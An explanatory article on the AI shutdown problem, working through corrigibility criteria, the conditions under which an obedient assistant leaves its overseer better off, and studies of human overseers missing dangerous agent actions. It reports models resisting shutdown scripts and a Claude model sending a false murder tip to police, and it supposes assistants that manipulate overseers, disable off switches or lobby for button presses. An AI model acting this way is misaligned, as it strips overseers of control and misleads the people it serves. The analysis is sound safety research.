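# When a Human Can Shut Down an AI Assistant: Proofs That the Human Benefits, and What They Assume

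## The shutdown problem and what a guarantee of benefit says

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to build an AI system that shuts down when a person asks it to, leaves that person free to ask, and otherwise does its work well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem the form that most later work uses. An off switch is enough for simple programs, but the problem becomes difficult when a system can plan ways to avoid being switched off.

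Later work asked whether a system that accepts shutdown, here called the assistant, leaves the person who watches it, the overseer, any better off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) proved that the overseer does at least as well, on average, as a level fixed in advance as acceptable if the assistant obeys shutdown requests, the overseer requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and shutdown is not itself harmful. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extended the result to a game where the assistant and the overseer each see only part of the situation, and added a set of goals meant to make the assistant obey.

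### Why an assistant might avoid shutdown

Omohundro (2008) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play once somebody switches it off, so a plan in which it stays on scores better against its goal than a similar plan in which it goes off. If the robot can foresee the switch-off and has an easy way to stop it, then its best plan includes stopping it. The same reasoning applies to a robot that fetches coffee, since it fetches less after shutdown. Neither robot has to fear death, because staying on is only a means to its goal. Soares and colleagues concluded that an agent maximising almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. They added that the incentive becomes a problem only when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, or building a new agent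 that has no button.

This argument has a gap, which Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An assistant may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can count against staying on, so showing that survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad reviews a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions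 also explained how to shut down, so some of the original effect was probably confusion. The theorems about benefit do not depend on whether assistants tend to resist shutdown, because they concern what follows when an assistant that could resist does not.

### The criteria of 2015

Soares and colleagues stated their criteria as demands on a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The assistant has one shutdown button, and its utility function should:

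1. give it a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way;
4. give it a reason to build helper programs and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise have it pursue its normal task.

An assistant that accepts correction and shutdown in this way, and does not undermine them, is *corrigible*. The 2015 paper also gives a wider, informal definition that includes repairing broken safety measures and not deceiving the programmers.

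Carey and Everitt's example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible shows how the first two criteria can fail separately. The chatbot might open a new window after the user has told it to stop, or it might steer the conversation so that the user never tells it to stop. The ban on causing the press also has a purpose, even though a machine that switches itself off seems harmless. A machine that scores higher when off than when working, but cannot reach its own button, has a reason to behave badly enough that people press the button for it. Thorstad leaves this requirement out of his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

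An assistant can meet the second and third criteria together only if its score after a press is neither too low nor too high. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this with an agent in charge of a car factory. The button in the simulation ends petrol-car production instead of shutting the agent down, but the incentives work the same way. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car earns 1 throughout. The agent switched to electric cars as soon as the button was pressed, but it also diverted part of its production capacity into lobbying people to press later, at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. When Holtman raised the reward for an electric car built after the press to 2, the same as for a petrol car before it, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

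Designers could hardly set that balance by hand for a real assistant, since the value of carrying on changes as the work goes well or badly. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a scheme, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, that corrects the assistant's score after a press so that the assistant expects the same score as it would have without one. With this correction, the assistant will not give anything up to change the odds of a press. But it now rates each plan by how well things go when nobody presses the button, and it can raise that rating by making sure the button goes down in all the bad cases. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The assistant rates watching the coin at 5. It rates building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the button then stays up only on heads, so it builds the arm.

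The scheme does even worse with successors, the systems an assistant builds. An assistant that writes the control software for heavy machinery will not accept even slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Holtman later proved that a modified design meets all five criteria in a large class of non-hostile worlds. Carey and Everitt cite that work, but wrote in 2023 that no algorithm so far satisfied the 2015 definition. The disagreement is partly over the definition, since Holtman used the five criteria and Carey and Everitt used the wider informal one.

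### Policies, priors and averages

Unlike the criteria, which concern incentives, the theorems about benefit concern the assistant's actions and their consequences. Stating these theorems requires a few terms from probability.

In a simple example, a household lets an assistant pay its bills. Nine bills in ten are genuine and one in ten is a fraud. These probabilities, before anyone looks at a particular bill, are the *prior*. Paying a genuine bill is worth 2 to the household because it avoids a late fee, paying a fraudulent one is worth −10, and leaving a bill unpaid is worth 0. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the assistant does in response to each thing it might observe. The *expected utility* of the policy "pay everything" is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8 per bill.

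Suppose the assistant can now see who sent each bill. Two bills in ten come from an unfamiliar address, and half of those are frauds. Bills from familiar addresses are all genuine. A *conditional expectation* is the same kind of average, taken only over the cases that fit what one has observed. For paying a bill from an unfamiliar address it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4, and for paying one from a familiar address it is 2. A policy of paying only familiar senders therefore earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 per bill, twice as much as paying everything. An overseer deciding whether to shut down an assistant similarly compares the expected value of letting it continue with that of shutting it down, given what she can see. The arm in the coin example exploits a conditional expectation, because the assistant itself picks which cases remain in the average.

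The human also has a policy, a rule for answering yes or no based on what she sees and hears. In Nayebi's game, the expected utility is an average over whole histories. Each history includes the true situation, what each party observes, the assistant's message and move, and the human's reply. The average depends on both policies, so a change in the human's policy can turn a good average into a bad one even if the assistant's policy stays the same.

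### What net human benefit means

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the expected human utility under it is at least zero (E[U] ≥ 0). Nayebi calls the same property net human benefit.

Zero can represent whatever level of benefit the human requires, because adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change how policies compare. Suppose the household wants at least 1 per bill, because it could achieve that by handling the bills itself. Subtracting 1 from every outcome lowers the value of paying everything to −0.2, so that policy no longer counts as beneficial, while the selective policy still does at 0.6. Requiring more makes the guarantee stronger but its condition harder to meet. Carey and Everitt's proof requires shutdown to be worth at least zero on average, and leaving a bill alone, which represents shutdown in this example, has fallen from 0 to −1.

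The guarantee also covers only the average, not each occasion. A household that pays everything comes out 0.8 ahead per bill on average but loses 10 on one bill in ten, and that bill could be the first. Carey and Everitt assume that the utilities already reflect any dislike of risk, so someone who dreads a large loss should give it a lower number. If the fraud counts as −30 instead of −10, paying everything averages −1.2 and fails the test. This is consistent, but it makes the guarantee depend heavily on whoever sets the utilities.

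For games of many rounds, Nayebi uses a second measure of benefit, the expected total value minus the value of immediate shutdown, so zero means the human is as well off as if the assistant had never started. He presents this as a generalisation of Carey and Everitt's definition, but the two agree only when shutdown is worth exactly zero on average. If continuing is worth −1 and shutdown −2, the assistant benefits the human by Nayebi's measure but not by Carey and Everitt's, which requires a value of at least zero.

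### Accepting shutdown and leaving the human better off

Whether an assistant accepts shutdown and whether it leaves the human better off are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Nayebi used two small cases of an off-switch game to prove that neither property implies the other (Proposition 2). In this model, the assistant acts at once, switches itself off, or waits for a human who may switch it off.

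In one case, acting is worth −2 to the human whatever the true situation, and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant always waits for permission, sends only truthful messages and leaves the switch alone, so it satisfies every criterion that applies to a single round (the one about successors does not). But the human always says yes, so the assistant acts and the human gets −2 every time.

In the other case, the assistant's action always benefits the human by a small amount ε > 0, while shutdown is worth 0. The assistant sends no message, disables the off switch and acts. The human gains ε every time but cannot stop it. Nayebi counts this as breaking the criterion of shutting down on request, because the assistant never waits for an answer. It also clearly breaks the criterion against preventing shutdown.

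Nayebi explains the result by saying that corrigibility concerns responsiveness to the human, while net benefit concerns the human's welfare. To prove that the two are independent, he needs only one invented world where an AI is corrigible but not net beneficial, and another where it is net beneficial but not corrigible. The proposition therefore doesn't show how often one property occurs without the other in practice.

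The case of the corrigible but harmful assistant also violates two conditions at once, so we cannot tell from it which violation caused the harm. The human lets the assistant continue although continuing (−2) is worse than stopping (−1), which violates the condition Carey and Everitt call vigilance. Shutdown is itself worth less than zero, which violates their condition of caution. We can separate the two effects by changing one number. In the table, acting is worth −2 throughout, the assistant always waits and obeys, and the entries give the expected human utility.

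| Value of shutdown | Human always says yes | Human requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (Nayebi's case) | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

If shutdown is worth −1 to the human, even a perfectly attentive human ends up below zero, because both available outcomes are negative. If shutdown is worth 0, caution holds and only vigilance fails. The human gets −2, although the assistant would have stopped and left her with 0 if she had said no.

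## The three conditions and the proof that the human does not lose

Carey and Everitt model the encounter between assistant and overseer as a chain of five events. The assistant makes a first decision, the overseer asks for shutdown or doesn't, the assistant makes a second decision, the assistant shuts down or stays on, and the human ends up better or worse off:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ and D₂ are the assistant's decisions. H is the human's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". S is what actually happens, with S = 0 meaning that the assistant is off. U is the human's utility. An arrow means that the earlier event can influence the later one. A particular problem can contain more events and arrows. For instance, the first decision may also affect the human directly.

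The chain is a causal model. Except for the two decisions, each event is determined by a fixed rule from earlier events and some independent randomness. The assistant's policy supplies the rules for the two decisions. With all the rules, we can calculate what will happen on average, and also what would happen if somebody set one event by hand, for example by forcing the assistant off. All three conditions for the theorem use this second kind of calculation.

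Because the human's request is one of the events with a fixed rule, the model allows any human behaviour, however careless, whereas the usual off-switch game assumes a human who is rational or nearly so. The model covers only a single request, but Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer interaction as a series of snapshots. In each snapshot, D₂ is the assistant's current decision and D₁ is everything it did before.

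In Carey and Everitt's minimal example of the model, half of a chatbot's users value the conversation and half dislike it. If the chatbot does not manipulate a user, she asks it to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation. Manipulation reverses her request. In their formulas, staying on is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who dislikes it, and shutdown is worth 0 to both. A chatbot that does not manipulate users and does as they ask therefore provides a value of 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest, an average of ½.

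### Why obeying is separate from being off

An ordinary machine turns off when somebody flips the switch. Nalisnick, in *The Off-Switch Problem*, lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, describes D₂ as an extra step at which the agent must agree to shut down. Carey and Everitt add S as a further event, because an agent can agree to shut down and still be on, or be off without having agreed.

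An assistant may agree to stop but fail to shut down fully. If it used its first decision to build helper programs that ignore shutdown requests, those helpers keep running after the assistant itself has stopped, and S = 0 requires them to be off too. Conversely, a person may turn a robot off by pulling the plug, whatever it decides at D₂.

The separation means the theorem depends on the result of a request, not on whether the assistant went along with it. It also makes the definition of shutdown important. Carey and Everitt suggest that ideally the assistant should stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, and note that researchers have paid little attention to defining this. An assistant that passes its unfinished work to another system, then switches itself off, has not shut down in their sense.

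### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Obedience* is the condition that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The expression do(H = 0) denotes an intervention in which we set the request to "shut down", whatever the overseer would have said, and leave every other rule unchanged. An obedient assistant must then shut down with certainty. This is stricter than requiring it to obey only the requests that people actually make. Imagine a variant of the chatbot that can tell directly whether a user values the conversation. It never manipulates anyone, stops for users who dislike the conversation, and would ignore a request from anyone who likes it. Users who like the conversation never ask it to stop, so it never disobeys an actual request, a weaker property that Carey and Everitt call obedience on distribution. Under the intervention, however, it stays on for the half of its users who like the conversation,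 so it shuts down with probability only ½ and is not obedient.

The benefit theorem needs only the weaker property, because it averages over things that really happen. The stronger property matters when an overseer might change her mind about what she wants.

For *vigilance*, let o stand for everything that the overseer's request depends on, such as what she sees, what she has been reading and what the assistant has told her. Let U₀ be the utility that the human would get if somebody forced the assistant off. The overseer is vigilant if, for every o that can occur,

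E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o] implies H = 0.

She asks for shutdown whenever, given the information she has, continuing has lower expected utility than shutting down. She may also ask at other times, so an overseer who always asks for shutdown is vigilant even if she knows nothing.

Carey and Everitt require the assistant's policy to *ensure* vigilance, meaning that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1 when the assistant follows it. An attentive person can still fail this condition because of something the assistant did to her beforehand. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the whole property as one that an assistant has only relative to a particular human and interaction.

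*Caution* is the condition that

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Caution requires that if somebody forced the assistant off, the human would on average be at or above the acceptable level. Carey and Everitt added this condition because an assistant could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They calculate U₀ under the assistant's policy, because its first decision can change the value of shutdown. In Nayebi's single-round game, that value depends only on the situation at the start, so the assistant cannot affect whether the condition holds.

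Caution requires only that shutting down is not harmful on average. A shutdown worth −4 in half of all cases and +4 in the other half satisfies it. Nalisnick describes the condition as "shutting down is never harmful", which is stronger than the formula on the same slide.

An assistant that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*. Obedience is the only condition defined without reference to the human's utility, so a tester could in principle check it without knowing what the human wants. Checking the other two requires at least some of that knowledge.

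The chatbot has two choices at each decision, which gives four simple policies. Shutdown is always worth 0 in this example, so caution holds throughout.

| First decision | Second decision | Average for the user | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | Do as she asks | ½ | None |
| Manipulate | Do as she asks | −½ | Vigilance |
| Leave the user alone | Do the opposite | −½ | Obedience |
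| Manipulate | Do the opposite | ½ | Obedience |

The last policy is as good for users as the first because its manipulation reverses each request and its disobedience reverses it back. The three conditions are therefore sufficient for a benefit but not necessary.

### The proof

Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 6 that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that if the assistant is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, then E[U] ≥ 0. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the same proof with a reason for each step.

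An observation o is *bad* if continuing is worth less than shutdown given o, that is, if E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o]. The proof first shows that the assistant is always off after a bad observation. Vigilance means the overseer requests shutdown after every bad observation. Obedience means the assistant would turn off if an intervention set the request to "shut down". Since the overseer has already made that request, the intervention would change nothing, so the assistant does turn off.

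The rest is a calculation in five lines:

1. E[U] = Σ over bad o of P(o) E[U | o] + Σ over other o of P(o) E[U | o]
2. ≥ Σ over bad o of P(o) E[U | o] + Σ over other o of P(o) E[U₀ | o]
3. = Σ over bad o of P(o) E[U₀ | o] + Σ over other o of P(o) E[U₀ | o]
4. = E[U₀]
5. ≥ 0

Line 1 splits the average according to what the overseer observes. Line 2 follows from the definition of "bad". At every other observation, continuing is worth at least as much as shutdown, so substituting the value of shutdown cannot raise the total. Line 3 holds because the assistant is off after every bad observation, so the human gets the value of shutdown there. Line 4 recombines the average. The assistant is forced off after the overseer makes her observation, so this doesn't change how likely each observation is. Line 5 follows from caution.

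There is a shorter way to see the result, and it also shows where any benefit comes from. For each observation o, let r(o) be the chance that the overseer lets the assistant run. Let g(o) be the expected gain from running, which is how much better off the human is, on average, when the overseer lets the assistant run than she would have been with a shutdown. If the assistant obeys, then

E[U] = E[U₀] + Σ P(o) × r(o) × g(o).

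When the human asks for shutdown, she gets the value of shutdown, because the assistant obeys. When she lets the assistant run, she gets that value plus the gain g(o), which may be negative. Vigilance means that r(o) = 0 wherever g(o) is negative, so the sum of gains has no negative terms. Caution means that the value of shutdown is at least zero. The total is therefore at least zero.

### An example with three observations

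Suppose a company's assistant is about to install an update on the company's servers. Shutting the assistant down leaves the servers as they are, which is worth 0. Before the update starts, the overseer sees a test report that is clean, contains warnings or contains failures.

| Test report | Probability | Gain from running | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | +4 | +2.0 |
| Warnings | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
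| Failures | 0.2 | −20 | −4.0 |

An overseer who stops the assistant only when the report contains failures gets 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3. One who always approves gets 2.3 − 4.0 = −1.7, and one who always stops the assistant gets 0.

Vigilance requires the overseer to stop the assistant after a report with failures and lets her do anything otherwise. An overseer who approves only clean reports is also vigilant, and she gets 2.0. So is one who approves only reports with warnings, and she gets 0.3. The theorem covers every vigilant overseer, so it can guarantee only what the worst of them gets, which is 0.

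The proof also covers an overseer with poor information. If the report shows only whether the tests were clean, she can't tell warnings from failures. Running the assistant is worth (0.3 − 4.0) / 0.5 = −7.4 on average in those cases, so a vigilant overseer stops it in all of them and averages 2.0 overall. If she sees no report, running it is worth −1.7 on average, so she always stops it and gets 0. Worse information reduces her benefit but never takes it below zero, provided she judges correctly from the information she has.

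### Removing each condition

The first condition to remove is obedience. Suppose the overseer asks for shutdown after every report with failures, but the assistant ignores her with probability p. Her average falls to 2.3 − 4p, which is negative once p exceeds 0.575. If the assistant ignores every request, her average is −1.7, the same as if she had never asked.

In this example, obedience could fail quite often without doing real harm, but only because a failed update loses the human just 20. If it lost her 2,000, an assistant that ignored one request in a hundred would also leave her at −1.7 on average. A theorem that holds for every possible size of loss therefore has to require obedience with certainty. Carey and Everitt prove more generally, in their appendix, that if a policy falls even slightly short of obedience or vigilance, the human's average is negative in some version of the problem.

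Without vigilance, the overseer who always approves gets −1.7 from a perfectly obedient assistant. A less obvious mistake is to compare continuing with 0 instead of with shutdown. Carey and Everitt introduce vigilance in words as asking for shutdown whenever letting the assistant proceed has negative expected utility, and Nayebi describes it similarly for one of his theorems, but their formulas compare continuing with shutdown. The two rules agree if shutdown is always worth 0, as it is for the servers. Otherwise, following the rule in words is not enough to guarantee that the human does not lose.

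Suppose that an overseer can tell apart two equally likely situations with these values:

| Situation | Shutdown | Running |
|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | −1 |
| Second | +4 | +0.5 |

Shutdown is worth 0 on average, so the caution condition holds. An overseer who stops the assistant whenever running has a negative value stops it in the first situation, which gives her −4, and lets it run in the second, which gives her +0.5. Her average is −1.75. An overseer who follows the formula must stop the assistant in the second situation, which gives her +4. If she lets it run in the first, she gets −1 there and averages +1.5.

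A change to the server example shows what caution adds. Running is still worth +4, +1 or −20, but an earlier decision by the assistant has now left the company dependent on it, so shutdown is worth −15. A vigilant overseer still stops the assistant after a report with failures, since −15 is better than −20. Her average is 2.3 − 0.2 × 15 = −0.7.

If shutdown is worth −25, running is better after every report, even one with failures, so the overseer no longer has any reason to ask for shutdown. She ends up at −1.7, as badly off as the careless overseer who always approves, even though the assistant has not disobeyed anyone and she has not overlooked anything.

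The first four lines of the proof do not use caution, so part of the result holds without it. The human is still no worse off, on average, than if somebody had forced the assistant off. With shutdown worth −25, the overseer's −1.7 is much better. But the assistant itself made shutdown that bad, so Carey and Everitt do not think doing better than shutdown is enough to show that the human benefits.

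### Two ways to value continuing

Carey and Everitt define vigilance using E[U | o], the average utility of what actually happens after the observation o. This average already accounts for what this overseer asks and how this assistant responds. Nayebi instead compares the value if the assistant's proposed action goes ahead with the value if it does not. Nalisnick's slides also compare "on" with "off" directly.

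The difference affects the proof when the assistant is obedient. After the report with failures, the overseer asks for shutdown, the assistant stops, and the human gets 0, so E[U | failures] is 0, not −20. As Carey and Everitt calculate it, continuing is no worse than shutdown here, because with an obedient assistant and a vigilant overseer, "continuing" means shutting down. The report with failures is therefore not a bad observation in the sense of the proof. There are no bad observations when the assistant obeys and the overseer is vigilant, so the first sum in each line of the calculation is empty.

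The condition still rules out some overseers. If the overseer approved after a report with failures, E[U | failures] would be −20, so the observation would be bad and she would fail the test. With an obedient assistant, the two ways of valuing continuing therefore count the same overseers as vigilant: those who never let it run when running would be worse than shutdown. Nayebi cites Proposition 6 in his proof of net human benefit, and the different definition does not undermine that proof. In his game, an assistant that waits for an answer carries out the proposed action after a yes and shuts down after a no.

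The definitions of vigilance disagree about disobedient assistants, such as the chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. A user who dislikes the conversation doesn't ask the chatbot to stop, because the manipulation has reversed her request, and the chatbot disobeys by shutting down. She gets 0, the value of shutdown, so she counts as vigilant under Carey and Everitt's definition. The table above therefore lists only obedience as failing for this chatbot. On a direct comparison of running with shutdown, she is not vigilant, because she didn't ask for shutdown even though it is worth 0 to her and running is worth −1.

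The choice also affects how much an overseer has to predict. In Nayebi's game, she judges one named action, and the rules ensure that the assistant performs it if she approves. In Carey and Everitt's model, the assistant makes another decision after her reply, so the value of continuing depends on what it then does, which might not be what it proposed. They point out that an overseer who knows more about the assistant's future behaviour can stay vigilant with fewer requests. Nalisnick lists the same problem as a limitation of the off-switch game, because it may be hard to make an agent carry out the exact decision it showed the human. Nayebi's condition is easier to apply, but it assumes that the assistant will do what the overseer approved, while Carey and Everitt's overseer has to predict what it will do.

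### What the guarantee leaves open

An assistant can meet all three conditions and still be useless. One that always shuts down immediately, whatever it is told, is obedient, and it is cautious as long as shutdown is harmless. Any overseer is vigilant towards it, because telling it to continue has the same result as telling it to shut down. The human gets only the value of shutdown, which may be 0. In the short form of the proof, all benefit above that level comes from the sum, so it depends on an assistant that does something worthwhile and an overseer who knows enough to let it.

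The conditions also leave room for manipulation. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious assistant that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or silence to avoid shutdown. It can still influence the overseer's mood, her preferences or her instructions about other matters, if it does enough good at the same time. Their example is an assistant that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. In the server example, the +4 after a clean report could be +10 from the update and −6 from something underhand the assistant does along the way. A vigilant overseer who knows this still doesn't have to stop it, because the total is better than shutdown. An assistant might even manipulate her into being vigilant, if its other work makes up for the harm.

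The conditions also allow *attempts* to deceive or manipulate, which the informal definition of 2015 forbids. An assistant that tried to deceive its overseer and always failed could still be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt accept this in exchange for a definition that people can test without looking inside the assistant or assuming that it maximises some utility function.

Finally, as with the household's bills, the guarantee covers only the average, even if the overseer and the assistant both do everything right. Suppose that after a clean report, the update brings +6 in 95 per cent of cases and −34 in the other 5 per cent. The average is still +4, so a vigilant overseer may approve it and lose 34.

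## The overseer's shutdown rule and the cost of missed shutdowns

In the server example, the overseer knew that running the assistant was worth +4 after a clean report and −20 after a report with failures. A real overseer has to estimate these values, and she will sometimes get them wrong. How much her errors matter depends on which cases she gets wrong, how common those cases are and how much harm follows.

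### What the overseer has to know

Carey and Everitt calculate the averages in the vigilance condition from the true probabilities, not from the overseer's beliefs. She can meet the condition with limited information, but she must draw the right conclusion from it. If running the assistant is worse on average than shutdown in the cases that fit what she has seen, she has to ask for shutdown, even if she has good reasons to believe that running it is better.

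To judge this, she has to predict what the assistant will do next. Suppose the update is still worth +4 after a clean report, but in one case in ten the assistant then deletes old backups, a loss of 50 for the company. The average falls to 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1. A vigilant overseer now has to stop the assistant after every clean report, even though the report is accurate and the update works. If she could tell in advance when it would delete backups, she could stop it only in those cases, and clean reports would add 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to her average instead of nothing.

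She also has to foresee the consequences of both continuing and stopping. Past experience is a limited guide when the assistant is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking many actions itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly across many uses, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, let alone test them all.

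Finally, she has to know what she wants, and people often decide this only once they see the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. Others changed their goal after seeing partial results. One participant asked for every tuna recipe on a site, saw that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that was good enough.

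However, vigilance only requires the overseer to know whether continuing is better or worse than stopping. She does not need a complete account of her values. Carey and Everitt observe that if somebody could write down the human's utility function, designers could build an assistant that maximises it, and shutdown requests would be much less useful. An overseer who rates the harm of a failed update at 5 instead of 20 still stops the update. She is most likely to misjudge cases where the two options are nearly equal, and those mistakes do little harm. Her mistakes are serious when she takes a large harm for a gain.

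### Why she may stop too often

If the overseer stops the assistant when it would have done good, she gets the value of shutdown instead of that good. As long as shutdown is acceptable on average, no number of unnecessary stops can take her below the acceptable level. The vigilance condition therefore restricts only her approvals.

An overseer who sees no test report has to treat every case alike, which in the server example meant stopping the assistant every time. If only one update in ten failed, with clean reports and warnings in the same proportion as before, she could approve every update, for an average value of about +0.6. That average would be negative if more than about 12.6 per cent of updates failed.

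So even an overseer who sees nothing needs to know roughly how often things go wrong. If she doesn't know that, the only way she can be sure of being vigilant is to always ask for shutdown. The theorem still holds in that case, but the assistant never does any work.

### What missed shutdowns cost

The short form of the proof also gives the cost of imperfect vigilance. For each bad observation, meaning here one after which running is worse than shutdown, let m(o) be the chance that she lets the assistant run anyway, and let h(o) be the harm, which is how much worse running is. If the assistant is obedient, the loss from missed shutdowns is

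L = Σ over bad o of P(o) × m(o) × h(o),

and her average is the value of shutdown, plus the gains after all other observations, minus L. She still benefits as long as L is no larger than the other two terms together.

In the server example, the only bad observation is a report with failures, which has probability 0.2 and harm 20. If the overseer misses a fraction m of these reports, she loses 0.2 × m × 20 = 4m on average. Her average payoff is then 2.3 − 4m, which reaches zero when she misses 57.5 per cent of them.

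This is the same limit as for an assistant that ignores requests, because the assistant keeps running if she doesn't ask or if it doesn't obey. If she misses 40 per cent of the failures and the assistant also ignores 40 per cent of her requests, it keeps running after 64 per cent of the failures and her average is −0.26. Either fault alone would have left her average above zero.

Now suppose that one update in a thousand would wipe the customer records, a loss of 100,000, and that the report contains signs of this. These cases replace some of the clean reports, which lowers her best possible average only from 2.3 to 2.296. But if she misses a share d of them, her average falls by a further 0.001 × d × 100,000 = 100d. Missing 2.3 per cent of them cancels all the benefit, and missing 5 per cent brings her average down to −2.7.

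An overall miss rate can therefore be very misleading. An overseer who stops every update with failures but overlooks every disaster catches 99.5 per cent of the bad cases, yet her average is −97.7.

She could hardly discover this from experience. At a miss rate of 2.3 per cent, she would expect to miss about one disaster in 43, or about one miss in every 43,000 updates. To learn the rate sooner, somebody would have to plant dangerous cases and count how many she stops.

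### How often people miss errors by agents

Anthropic, an AI company, ran a test of this kind on Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask the user for permission before running a command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The experimenters had 1,053 paid professional testers each work through a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped the command in 13.6 per cent of sessions, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

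Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that the automated check does better. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad command could not hurt them. But Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

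Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence about users' vigilance, since most prompts are for safe commands. If 3 per cent of commands were dangerous, a perfect overseer would also approve 97 per cent. The decline over a session is better evidence that people stop reading, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous throughout.

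Psychologists have long studied this as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for it in programming. They gave each of 36 people six small Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied checks caught, and in two it had a defect that they missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not prove the code correct. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent.

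Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

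In the theorem's terms, a programmer who doesn't read the code has observed only that the checks passed. About half of the solutions that passed contained a defect, so a vigilant overseer who knew only this could accept the code only if it was worth having despite an even chance of being wrong. Participants were unlikely to have guessed those odds at the outset, but they were also far too confident in the result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

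In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly. They spotted 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with text that linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

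The table applies some of these rates to the server example. It assumes that the overseer misses reports with failures as often as these people and this system missed errors, and that she approves everything else.

| Who checks | Bad cases caught | Average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −1.50 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | −1.16 |
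| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | 39% | −0.12 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, with requirements listed | 65% | +0.91 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | +1.86 |

These averages are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the studies differ in how hard the errors were to see, and a report containing the word "failures" is easier to act on than a hidden defect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so they may not reflect how developers supervise agents at work. Still, none of the checkers in the table, including the automated one, comes close to the 97.7 per cent of disasters that the overseer must catch in the customer-records example.

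### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

In the experiments, somebody was at least looking at the agent's work, which is not always true in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

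Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not noticed it either, because the site had marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

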